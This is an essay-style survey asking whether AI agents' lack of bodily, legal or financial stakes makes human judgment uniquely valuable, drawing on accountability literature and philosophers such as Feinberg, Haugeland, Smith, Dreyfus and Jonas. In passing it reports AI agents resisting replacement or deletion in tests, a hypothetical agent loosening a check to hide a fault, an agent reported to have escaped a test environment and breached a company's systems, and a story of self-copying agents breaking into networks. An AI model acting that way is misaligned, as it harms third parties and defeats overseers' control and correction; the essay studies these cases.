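# Whether AI Agents' Lack of Bodily Stakes Makes Human Judgment Uniquely Valuable

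## The argument from stakes, premise by premise

The argument from stakes is a case for keeping people in charge of decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could make. A person who decides badly may get hurt, go to prison or lose a livelihood. None of this happens to an AI system, and the people and organisations around it bear the harm from its bad decisions. Some conclude from this that human judgment has a value AI judgment lacks, and that people should therefore keep both the responsibility and the power to decide.

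A precursor of the argument is a page usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training course. Its premise is that "a computer can never be held accountable", and its conclusion is "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author dated the page to internal training in 1979 and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the corporate collection several times and found no trace of it, which proves little, since branch offices apparently often made material that no one archived. The date therefore rests on one person's word. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, calls the slogan hard to track down. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's own website, nevertheless quotes it, citing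 an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", and then answers "Maybe" to whether AI should make management decisions.

The page's conclusion does not follow from its premise. A manager who lets a computer decide can answer for its decisions, much as a manager answers for a badly chosen supplier. The argument needs a further premise, that accountability must sit with whatever makes the decision. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, also attacks the original premise. He grants that nobody can socially punish a computer, but regards social punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Companies can watch a computer constantly, rewrite it or replace it, and they could never treat an employee that way. If better behaviour is the only purpose of accountability, computers are easier to hold accountable than employees. A defender of the page has to show that facing consequences contributes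 something to a decision that repairing the decision-maker cannot.

### A hospital case and the basic terms

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI agent reads a patient's chart and lab results, proposes a dose of a blood thinner, and sends the order to the pharmacy once a nurse approves it on a screen. One day the agent proposes too high a dose. The nurse approves it, the patient bleeds and needs surgery, and the hospital pays compensation. The nurse may lose sleep over the error, or a job, or in a bad case a licence, but the patient receives the drug, so the nurse's own body is never at risk.

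An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools or other systems, beyond producing text for a person to read. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes one whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation by reading the error logs, changing the settings and resubmitting the run. The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the hospital. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use the word a little more narrowly, for whoever has the authority to set or revise the system's goal, and they call those whose interests the system should serve, such as the patient, its beneficiaries.

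A *stake* is something a decision-maker stands to lose or gain from the outcome of its own decision. A *bodily stake* is a stake in one's own injury, pain, imprisonment or death. This definition of a stake is stricter than everyday usage because it counts only what the decision-maker itself could lose or gain. In the hospital case, the patient lost the most but had no part in choosing the dose, so the bleeding was nobody's stake in the decision.

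Bearing a consequence also differs from predicting one. The agent may have estimated the risk of bleeding more accurately than any doctor on the ward, but it was no worse off when the bleeding happened. DeBardeleben gives the example of the simulation agent, which may foresee that loosening the error tolerance will hide a fault in the physics and still loosen it, because its instructions reward finishing the run. DeBardeleben argues that better prediction makes an agent more competent but does not give it "a personal future to protect".

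*Judgment* means deciding what to do when rules do not settle the matter and someone has to weigh what is important. Reading a dose off a weight chart requires no judgment, but choosing one for a frail patient who has a clot and often falls requires a good deal. *Decision authority* is the recognised power to make, approve or veto a decision, which the nurse formally has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user, calls a user in this position an "approver". The agent consults the approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential step. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals", such as a nurse might give to the fortieth correct-looking dose of a shift, as an open problem at this level.

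### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents bear no bodily or legal consequences for what they decide.
2. Some human beings do bear such consequences.
3. Bearing consequences gives a decision-maker's judgment a value it would otherwise lack.
4. No *substitute stake*, meaning a loss that people could make an AI agent face in place of bodily or legal consequences, supplies that value.

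   Therefore human judgment is uniquely valuable.
5. Those who bear the consequences should decide.

   Therefore humans should hold decision authority.

The first premise combines a fact about how engineers build these systems with a fact about law, and legislatures can change the law. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, searched 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals for conditions under which nobody can be held to account. They call one of these conditions sanction incapacity: nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system, because it is neither a legal person nor a being that can carry blame. Scholars gave reasons for this, while the interviewees often just asserted it, in eight passages with no counterpart in the papers. An engineering manager told them, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail." That is hard to dispute as a description of AI agents today,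 though *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that law will need the option of holding agents themselves accountable.

DeBardeleben's version of the premise covers more than punishment. An AI agent has no career or professional standing, and prison cannot deter it. Its operators can retrain it, take away its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben counts these as engineering adjustments to a component. DeBardeleben calls it an "accountability asymmetry" when the component selects the action but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Whether or not AI systems are conscious, the claim depends on whether retraining happens *to* an agent in the way that dismissal happens to a nurse. Masley and DeBardeleben describe the same interventions but disagree on this point.

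The word "some" matters a great deal in the premise about human beings, because people bear consequences unevenly and those who decide are often well shielded from them. If only bodily stakes count, the argument gives the nurse's approval no more value than the agent's proposal, since the dose can't physically harm either of them. A defender can reply that the nurse's job and licence count too. That would give the nurse's approval more value, but the explanation would no longer depend on having a body, and the question would become whether an AI agent could have something like a licence to lose.

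### Three readings of the third premise

The argument depends mostly on the premise that bearing consequences gives judgment its value, and this premise can mean at least three different things. A similar ambiguity has come up in the debate over AI in military targeting. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that where human judgment belongs depends on why it is wanted, whether for safety, for assigning responsibility, for dignity or for the stability of institutions. A human check that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

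On the *constitutive* reading, having stakes is part of what judgment is. Choosing a dose by weighing the risk of a bleed against the risk of a stroke requires that harm matter to whoever is choosing, and nothing matters to something that cannot be harmed. An AI agent may choose the correct dose, but on this reading its choice only resembles a judgment. Showing that agents are accurate could not refute this claim, because the claim is about what judgment is.

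Among recent writers on AI, Wood and Rebera (2026) come closest to the argument from stakes, but they do not make it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, they draw on Aristotle's picture of the virtuous person, who sees what a situation calls for and responds rightly in both action and feeling. They hold that people bring this capacity to oversight in addition to their capacity to take responsibility. In their example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant as a lawful target but miss the features of the scene that would make a decent soldier hold fire. But they ground the capacity in character, training and experience, and a person could have all of these while deciding from complete safety. They also argue that if such perception could be put into rules, engineers would probably have put it into the machines already.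 This argument is weaker than it looks, because modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities from examples, without anyone writing the rules down, so a skill may be within their reach even if it resists codification.

On the *performance* reading, stakes make decisions better. People who may suffer for an error take more care, which is the idea behind "skin in the game", a phrase the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb made popular. DeBardeleben relies on a version of it. A computational scientist who is tempted to switch off an inconvenient check knows before deciding that the shortcut may have consequences for them, whereas a lawsuit against the laboratory comes after the damage. Experiments can test whether stakes improve decisions.

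It is also a comparative claim, so it gives the argument only limited support. Suppose fear of losing a licence makes nurses ten per cent more careful, but the hospital's AI agent, which has no such fear, still makes half as many dosing errors as they do. Stakes would then improve human judgment without making it better than the agent's. DeBardeleben concedes that many AI systems will outperform many people on many tasks. Masley's objection also applies here, since anyone who values stakes only for the behaviour they produce has no reason to prefer them to another method that produces more of it.

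On the *answerability* reading, stakes matter because they make the decider someone we can properly ask to justify the decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze reads the IBM page this way in "Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making", on the Blog of the APA. When a human adviser turns down a loan application, the applicant can ask for the reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor or regulator, who may correct the error or punish the adviser. The applicant may have no one to ask when a computer makes the decision. Goetze adds that greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because even an accurate system makes some errors and a technically correct output can still do harm. Masley's point about better behaviour therefore does little to weaken this reading. A commenter on Masley's post raised the same worry, arguing that a driver's account of an accident draws, however imperfectly,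 on thinking that took place, while an AI system may produce a plausible story with no connection to its actual computation.

The answerability reading leaves unclear why a body should be necessary. On the usual definition, which Nguyen and colleagues take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, accountability requires an actor who must explain and justify conduct to a forum, a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and consequences that the actor may face. *Answerability* is the explaining and justifying, and *accountability*, in the sense of being subject to sanctions for how one used one's authority, adds the consequences. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want hospitals and other users of AI to record who acted on a model's output and who could have overruled it, but they insist that such a record gives only answerability. If it can change nothing,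 they write, "the name is decoration". So stakes matter on this reading because they give the forum's questions force. But the sanctions Rosenbacke and colleagues have in mind are institutional, and most of them would not affect a nurse's body.

The premise that no substitute stake will do faces a different test under each of the three readings. Suppose the hospital's agent must post a deposit, which it forfeits if a patient is harmed. If stakes matter because they improve decisions, the deposit is as good as a body, provided the agent doses more carefully because of it. If they matter because they make someone answerable, the deposit falls short, since the patient gets money but no explanation. And if a capacity to be harmed is part of judgment itself, money is irrelevant, and only a change in what the agent is could help. An argument that relies on one reading for the third premise and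 another for the fourth does not show that human judgment is uniquely valuable, even if each premise is true in its own sense.

### From value to authority

The last step, from the value of human judgment to human decision authority, needs a principle about who ought to decide. A surgeon's expertise makes their opinion valuable, but the patient may still refuse the operation. The fifth premise supplies such a principle, that those who bear the consequences should decide. Taken literally in the hospital case, it favours the patient, who bled, and perhaps the hospital, which paid. It gives little support to the nurse's authority to decide and none to the authority of human beings as a class.

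Rosenbacke and colleagues also connect stakes with authority, but in the opposite direction. On their definition, an AI system is under control only if somebody can notice that it is going badly wrong, object, halt it and undo what it did, and also "has something to lose by not doing so". This requires people with authority to have a stake, but it doesn't imply that everyone with a stake should have authority. A hospital could meet the requirement by choosing approvers for their competence and then attaching consequences to careless approval, provided it also gave them the time and power to refuse. Without that time and power, the approvers would have what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, in which people answer on paper for something they cannot stop in practice.

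Accepting the first two premises does not require accepting the final conclusion either. DeBardeleben accepts both but says it does not follow that people should never use autonomous systems. DeBardeleben recommends matching the controls to what an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo, so a program that only summarises logs needs little supervision, while one that can alter records needs a second approver for sensitive actions. That approver may be a person or an independent system, which would have no more at stake than the agent it checks.

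Human authority can also be defended without any premise about stakes. Li and colleagues start from the limits of a system's own records. If the hospital's chart gives the wrong body weight, every check that relies only on the chart will pass the dose, and the error will show only when something outside the chart, such as a scale, supplies the true figure. They accept automating checks of this sort once someone has validated them. But they reserve authorising and revising the system's purposes for people and institutions, arguing that a system meant to serve human purposes must take those purposes from someone entitled to set them. On that account, the hospital's managers would hold authority over the agent's goals even if none of them stood to lose anything from a wrong dose.

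## What it means to have something at stake

Whether AI agents have nothing to lose, as the argument's first premise implies, depends on what counts as a loss. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined an interest as a stake, meaning that a person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He admitted that this definition is circular, because explaining "gain or lose" requires some idea of what an interest is, but he added limits that make it useful. Wanting something is not enough. A football fan who has placed no bet usually has no stake in the result, however much they want their team to win. A want creates a stake only if it is stable and deep-rooted, and its object is something the person can reasonably hope for and influence. Disappointment is not in itself a loss, although people are often disappointed because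 they have lost something.

Feinberg also distinguished welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests include health and enough money to live on, and a person can have an interest in health without wanting it. Ulterior interests, such as finishing a book or raising a family, exist only because the person wants those things. An AI agent has no health, so the case that it has something at stake depends mostly on whether it can have something like an ulterior interest.

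### Five kinds of stake

A bodily stake, as defined earlier, includes imprisonment, so it can come from a court sentence as well as from an accident. A *legal stake* is a stake in one's own legal position, which could be changed by a conviction, a lost licence or a duty to pay damages. A *financial stake* is a stake in one's own money or property. A *reputational stake* is a stake in how willing others will be to trust or hire one later, and a *goal-based stake* is a stake in whether something one is trying to bring about happens. These kinds overlap. A fine involves both a legal and a financial stake, and a doctor who loses a licence for negligence usually loses income and reputation too.

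An AI agent that runs only as software has no body to injure or lock up. Under current law it has no legal stake either. It may spend from a company's account, but the company owns the money and bears any loss. Whether the agent has a reputation at stake is less clear. Customers may stop trusting a model that makes mistakes, which hurts its developer. The agent itself would lose something only if it lasted long enough to deal with those customers again and their distrust mattered to it. DeBardeleben notes that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about themselves, and that a call to a language model often carries nothing over from the previous one unless developers build memory around it.

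Goal-based stakes are the most plausible kind. *How to Count AIs* argues that agents already pursue goals of their own. An agent that organises a poetry reading chooses the venue and the guests, and tries something else when a plan fails, often without anyone reviewing these decisions. Its goals come from its training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the circumstances, so they don't exactly match anyone else's. The paper attributes goals to agents in order to predict and influence their behaviour, and takes no position on whether anything matters to them. It compares the way agents adjust to avoid losses with the way bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. A chess program also adjusts to avoid losses, and will give up a pawn to save its queen, but few people would say that the program is worse off when it loses the queen.

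The agent organising the reading meets Feinberg's standard better than the football fan does in one respect, because its efforts affect the result. But its goal may last only as long as the job, which makes it more like a passing wish to go to the cinema than a wish to raise a family. An agent that kept its memories and worked on one project for years would come closer to having a stake in it.

### Predicting a loss and bearing one

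Predicting harm is different from being exposed to it. A weather forecaster can predict a flood in a distant valley without being in danger, and a baby asleep in that valley is in danger without predicting anything. DeBardeleben's simulation agent is like the forecaster, because it foresees what a looser error tolerance will hide but isn't exposed to the consequences. Better foresight would not change that. It could even do harm, as DeBardeleben points out, because an agent with the wrong objective can use good predictions to find cleaner shortcuts, or changes whose drawbacks appear only later.

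If goals count as stakes, though, the simulation agent has a stake in finishing the run, because it fails at its task if the run crashes. It has no stake in whether the physics is right. A scientist who loosens the same tolerance also wants the run to finish, but has other interests that outlast the task, including a career that the hidden fault may damage a year later.

DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 incident in which an agent that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability. It then compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. On DeBardeleben's reading, the agent was pursuing its assigned objective throughout, still looking for solutions to the benchmark. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but that harm did not count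 as failure at the agent's task.

### Whether shutdown or retraining is a loss

The best argument that AI agents have something at stake is that operators can shut them down, retrain them or stop them from reaching their goals. But damaging a thing is not always bad for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, slashing the canvas would harm its owner and the public but would not be bad for the painting. Whether being shut down, retrained or thwarted can be bad for an agent depends on what gives something interests, and philosophers disagree about that.

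On an experience-based account, things go badly for a being only through what it feels or the good experiences it misses, so shutting down an AI agent that feels nothing does not harm it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that this account does not rule out wellbeing in AI agents as firmly as it seems to. They agree that agents probably have no pleasure if pleasure is a distinctive feeling. But many philosophers think an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it. On some versions of that theory, an agent could have pleasure if it kept track of how well the world was satisfying its desires, and engineers could add that ability. A sceptic can reply that keeping track of satisfied desires is not pleasure unless the agent already has experiences.

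Desire-based accounts make it easier for AI agents to have something at stake. They hold that a being is worse off when it does not get what it wants. On a common theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Smallville, a simulated town whose characters each run on a language model with written memories and goals. One character, described as planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident and asked what they would like to do there. If the researchers had deleted that character on 13 February, it would not have got what it wanted, and so on this account it would have been worse off.

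But a disposition to act may not be enough to give an agent something at stake. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off. Turning on more radios would hardly make his life better. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires for things that genuinely attract a person. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone in Quinn's imagined state could reason carefully about how to reach the next radio without seeing any point in turning it on.

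Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose a test of whether a goal is the agent's own. The agent passes if it keeps to the goal without a current instruction to, even when that means giving something up, and revises the goal when given reasons. An agent that passed would be a better candidate for having something to lose than the party planner. Yoshizawa and Kanai acknowledge a serious rival view, that only a being that can have good or bad experiences has any welfare.

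Even if desires are enough, retraining is a strange sort of loss. Feinberg observed that when people's ultimate wants change, their interests change too. If engineers replace an agent's goal, the retrained agent has no interest in the old one, so only the agent as it was before could have lost anything. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports an analysis by Moret that takes this possibility seriously. According to the paper, the two main risks to AI welfare in that analysis are training by reward that conflicts with a system's own goals and overly tight limits on its behaviour. Even so, a dismissed nurse still wants to be a nurse and has to live with the dismissal, while a retrained agent may keep neither the old goal nor any memory of losing it. This difference supports DeBardeleben's view that retraining resembles repair more than punishment.

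On a biological account, something can have a stake without having feelings or desires. Drought is bad for a tree because the tree is a living thing that has to keep itself going. Software does not have to do this. If someone cuts the power, a saved copy can resume where it stopped. An agent that had to maintain itself or break down for good would be a different case. The biological account therefore gives the clearest reason to deny that today's agents have stakes. But on this account trees also have something at stake, and trees make no judgments, so being alive cannot be enough to give judgment its value.

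In practice, shutdown is often reversible. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values, and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to resist. Anthropic also cites the models' own welfare, which it calls its most speculative reason. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter for its essays. In a retirement interview, the model said it was "at peace" with retiring, but this is weak evidence either way, since Anthropic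 warns that the context of such interviews can bias the answers.

### Which entity would lose

Any loss must also fall on a particular agent, and AI agents are hard to tell apart. *How to Count AIs* illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which a householder accepts the Claude app's offer to speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service running on another company's model, GPT-7. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the routers and consults a mapping service called MeshBoost, while Amazon's Alexa coordinates the work. Three months later the FBI arrives. One or more of the agents had found weaknesses and entered default passwords, so the home network has been using neighbouring access points, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents no longer exist. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised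 one of the routes, but nobody claims it, and MeshBoost says it only relays users' data.

The paper separates two tasks for the investigators. One is to establish *thin identity*, which links an act to a human being or a company. Here, they would have to find out who was instructing the unclaimed Claude. It might have been the householder (through Alexa), MeshBoost, or a stranger who had set a trap. The paper compares this to the rules that make banks verify their customers, and predicts resistance because makers and users of agents are safer from liability when nobody can trace the agents' acts. Even a successful trace would only put the loss on a person or a company, so the agents would still have nothing at stake.

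*Thick identity* identifies a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on whatever made the choice. The paper illustrates the difficulty using identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them. The authorities should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, because the twins share a goal only in the second.

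The same goes for the eighteen Claudes. If they all share one goal, deleting the copy that authorised the route does little to set back that goal, because the other seventeen can carry on. But some goals count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If each copy wants to finish its own task in this way, deleting one could be a loss to that copy but not to the others. Investigators could not easily tell which kind of goal the copies have, because researchers understand little of what goes on inside these models, and copies with different goals may behave alike. Examining the hardware would not settle it either, because a single conversation can move between chips on different continents.

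Operators routinely delete temporary agents that have done their work well, so deletion is not necessarily a penalty, even though it looks like the closest thing an AI agent has to a death penalty. If the Qwen agents were going to be deleted whatever they did to the contractor's network, deletion was not a stake in the sense used here, because it did not depend on the outcome of their decisions.

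Yoshizawa and Kanai count agents differently because they are interested in welfare. They treat each running copy as something that might have its own good or bad life, even when copies have identical memories and goals. On that view, there could be eighteen victims in the story, even if the law had good reason to treat them as one agent. *How to Count AIs* would avoid much of the philosophical difficulty by having agents act through a new kind of company, an algorithmic corporation, whose property courts could seize.

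What an agent tries to protect is unreliable evidence of whether it has something at stake. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five freely downloadable models on short exchanges that stated what the model's "I" refers to and when that thing ends. Some versions learned to identify with their weights, others with a running process, a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Although the exchanges expressed no wishes or values, the versions that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and those that identified with a running process objected to ending it 52 points more often. The versions that identified with their weights also approved their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 per cent if the replacement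 was an unrelated model.

The models chose between options in imaginary scenarios and could not act on their choices. But the experiment suggests that developers can change which event a model treats as its own end by changing how the model describes itself. A model's resistance to deletion is therefore poor evidence that deletion is a loss for it. People also disagree about what the self is, but a fall from a high roof will usually kill a person whatever they believe.

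### How much people have at stake

Some people bear bodily or legal consequences for their decisions, but the size and kind of those consequences vary greatly. A pilot aboard an aircraft has the clearest bodily stake, since a crash that kills the passengers will probably kill the pilot too. Even this stake covers only some of the pilot's decisions. For example, flying a noisy route over a town at night disturbs the people below without harming the pilot.

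A drone operator may be thousands of kilometres from the target, so a missile that hits the wrong house cannot injure them. They may still face a court martial, and imprisonment is a bodily stake. But prison is unlikely for an honest mistake, and the operator risks far less than the people in the house. If a bodily stake made judgment valuable, moving a pilot from the cockpit to a control room would remove much of that value, even with the same training and the same target.

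A corporation has no body, yet it can lose property, contracts and its reputation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, explain that the law can reach corporations through registration, designated agents and headquarters. Similarly, under maritime law, when a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, even though the ship can't suffer. If a corporation counts as bearing consequences, then having something at stake requires neither a body nor feelings, and AI agents lack legal and financial stakes only because the law has not given them any. If the real losers are the corporation's shareholders and employees, then it is in much the same position as an AI agent, because the consequences fall on the people around it.

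A surgeon who has a few weeks to live and performs one last operation will not be injured by a mistake, and has little to fear from a lawsuit or a lost licence. But the surgeon still has a reputation and wants the patient to live. On Feinberg's account, that wish can be a real stake, because someone who has a lasting desire for another person's good, as a loving parent does, is harmed when that person is harmed. Most patients would probably still trust this surgeon's judgment. But the wish for the operation to succeed is a goal-based stake, the kind that an AI agent could most plausibly have.

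A fixed fine gives a very rich person almost no financial stake. A $1,000 fine takes half the savings of someone who has $2,000, but a hundred-thousandth of a $100 million fortune. The same penalty may leave the first person unable to pay rent and go unnoticed by the second. A decision-maker's stake therefore depends on how large the loss is relative to what they have, as well as on whether they bear it.

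Most office decisions carry no bodily stake for the person who makes them. Someone who approves an invoice or refuses a loan will not be hurt if the decision is wrong, and will go to prison only for something like fraud. When such decisions do put someone at risk of physical harm, it is usually someone else. If a warehouse manager shortens the breaks on a night shift, for example, the workers who lift the boxes may injure their backs, whereas the manager risks a complaint.

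## Whether good judgment requires a vulnerable body

Loan officers and warehouse managers face no physical danger from their own decisions, yet many of those decisions seem to require judgment. On the constitutive reading of the third premise, having stakes is part of what judgment is. These cases make that reading harder to defend if the stakes must be bodily. People drawn to this reading often conflate three claims. The *care claim* is that judging requires caring how things turn out. The *self claim* is that caring requires having something at stake for oneself. The *body claim* is that this stake must be in one's own body. The argument needs all three to rule out software on the ground that it can't be hurt, but most of the philosophers it draws on did not hold all three.

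### Haugeland on giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language* that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He was writing about what a computer would need in order to understand ordinary English, rather than to make decisions. He described four ways in which the meaning of a passage depends on something larger, which Lemelin (2025) reviews in *Haugeland's understanding*. A chess move makes sense only given the rules and the earlier moves. "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" requires common sense about what people do with wet raincoats. In a detective story, only the whole plot shows which words matter. And some stories make sense only to a reader who cares about who they themselves are.

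Haugeland illustrated the last kind with a story repeated in *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University. A friend of his had a tame white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. The story is funny because she was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that only a being with a sense of itself that matters to it and that events can compromise could understand embarrassment. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful", and he thought a translator who missed the embarrassment could not choose correctly.

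Contrary to this prediction, language models now translate such stories competently. Lemelin accepts that they also seem to meet Haugeland's other three conditions. ChatGPT worked out that the raincoat was wet, not the bathtub, and explained why the other reading would be odd. Lemelin concludes that the models are doing something different in kind, though one could instead conclude that understanding a story doesn't require caring about anything. He rejects the comparison with birds and aeroplanes, which both really fly, though by different means. In his view, care changes the whole ability rather than adding to one that people and machines share, so a model that produces the same translation as a person has still not read the story.

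That protects Haugeland from counterexamples, but also makes his claim less useful for choosing between a person and a machine. If no output could show that a model understands, we can't predict its output from its lack of understanding. A hospital could learn from Lemelin that only the nurse understands the patient's chart, but not that the nurse will choose better doses.

Haugeland accepted the self claim, since his reader has to care about who they are, but he did not accept the body claim. The woman with the rat risked her dignity. In his later work on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, facing death is central to taking responsibility, but this death is not biological. Lemelin explains that it is the collapse of the practices and standards through which people make sense of their lives. "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" Haugeland asked.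 His example is a scientist willing to abandon the framework a whole career rests on if it stops working.

He also wrote that nothing can really matter to machines because they lack personality "at present", which leaves open the possibility that this could change. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses his work and Heidegger's to argue that, with enough time, people might make computers give a damn.

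### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, applied the phrase to judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He contrasted judgment with *reckoning*, the kind of calculation computers excel at. In a talk abstract for the Santa Fe Institute, he described judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and is accountable to the situation at hand. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his further condition that a system must tell appearance from reality and "care about the difference". Suppose the hospital's agent calculates a dose from the weight on the chart. Someone exercising judgment in Smith's sense would treat the chart as a record of an actual person, who may weigh something else, and would care if the record was wrong.

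Smith clearly held that good judgment requires caring about the world, but his word "dispassionate" fits poorly with the argument that it also requires a personal stake. Mitchell explains that Smith meant fair, unbiased and open-minded, and that he combined this with care in the phrase "dispassionate passion". A personal stake can interfere with that kind of care. For example, courts expect a judge who owns shares in a company to withdraw from its lawsuit, because what the judge stands to lose could bias the ruling.

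Smith thought that a judging system needs a self of some kind. To take something as an object, it must also take itself to be a knower, but a knower need not have anything to lose. He expected people to share the world with "synthetic intelligent creatures", so he did not think intelligence had to be biological. He objected that no approach to AI, existing or on the horizon, had begun to show how to build judgment.

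Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's conception of judgment "highly idealized", which matters when comparing people with AI agents. Smith himself called judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire, so he did not suppose that people always meet it. A nurse who approves the fortieth dose of a shift without really looking at it is not exercising judgment in his sense. His distinction between judgment and reckoning gives a reason to want judgment in important decisions, but putting a person in charge does not guarantee it. Smith's two main fears were that people would rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment, and that, impressed by what reckoning can do, they would start to expect only reckoning from each other.

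### Risk in Dreyfus and need in Jonas

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the body a larger role. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a revised edition of a 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) argued that people see what is relevant because they have bodies, skills and needs, rather than working it out through rules. The chapter *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior* raises the possibility that detached, logical thinking depends on more basic and involved forms of intelligence shared with animals. In a 2007 essay on Heidegger-inspired AI, Dreyfus added that a program would need a model of a body very like ours, with its pleasures and pains, to find the same things significant as we do. This is an argument that a humanlike sense of relevance needs something like a human body, but it doesn't include the claim that the body must be in danger when a decision is made.

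Dreyfus's argument about risk concerns how people learn. In *On the Internet* (2001), he described how a learner who has outgrown simple rules faces too many details to attend to and has to choose a plan without knowing whether it is right. Because the choice is their own, success delights them and failure hurts. Dreyfus thought that this emotional involvement turns experience into intuition. He cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses, in which trainees who kept an emotional distance from their successes and mistakes did not become experts. But these nurses risked remorse, not harm to their own bodies. The argument also describes only how humans learn. Training changes an AI model in response to its errors too, and experiments would have to show whether it can reach the same skill without remorse.

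*The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), by the philosopher Hans Jonas, makes the best case that good judgment requires a vulnerable body. Unlike a stone, an organism lasts only by constantly replacing the matter it is made of, so it needs things from outside and dies if it fails to get them. Jonas believed that concern begins with this metabolism, because an organism's situation can be good or bad *for it*. He contrasted this with a torpedo steering itself towards a ship, where the purpose belongs to the people who fired the torpedo.

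Jonas's argument supports the biological account of stakes, and with it the self claim and the body claim. But like the example of the tree, it does not explain judgment. Jonas and Smith use "care" in different senses, so combining their arguments does not show that judgment needs a life that can end. In Jonas's sense, an amoeba cares about keeping itself going. Smith's judge is committed to getting the world right, sometimes to the judge's own detriment. An engineer who reports a dangerous fault and loses a job over it cares in Smith's sense by acting against some of the interests that a concern for self-preservation would protect.

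### Two recent restatements

Shakeri (2026) argues in *The Metaphysics We Train* that any decision with irreversible consequences requires a being who can suffer from being wrong. The argument draws on Heidegger, for whom people care because they know they will die, which limits their time and makes their choices urgent. Shakeri holds that an AI model does not die in this sense and so has no care, writing, "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care." Without care, the model cannot ask whether it should be pursuing its objective at all. In Shakeri's example, a medical triage algorithm cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. A human manager in the same position might feel that something was deeply wrong, but the algorithm has no such discomfort.

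If Haugeland read Heidegger correctly, the step from death to rotting is doubtful even on Heidegger's terms, because a scientist whose field collapses can be in good health. Shakeri also admits that people and institutions often chase a number without questioning it, and claims only that people are able to feel the anxiety that makes them stop. That is a small difference on which to base a rule about who decides, and a hospital considering such a rule would want to know how often its managers do stop.

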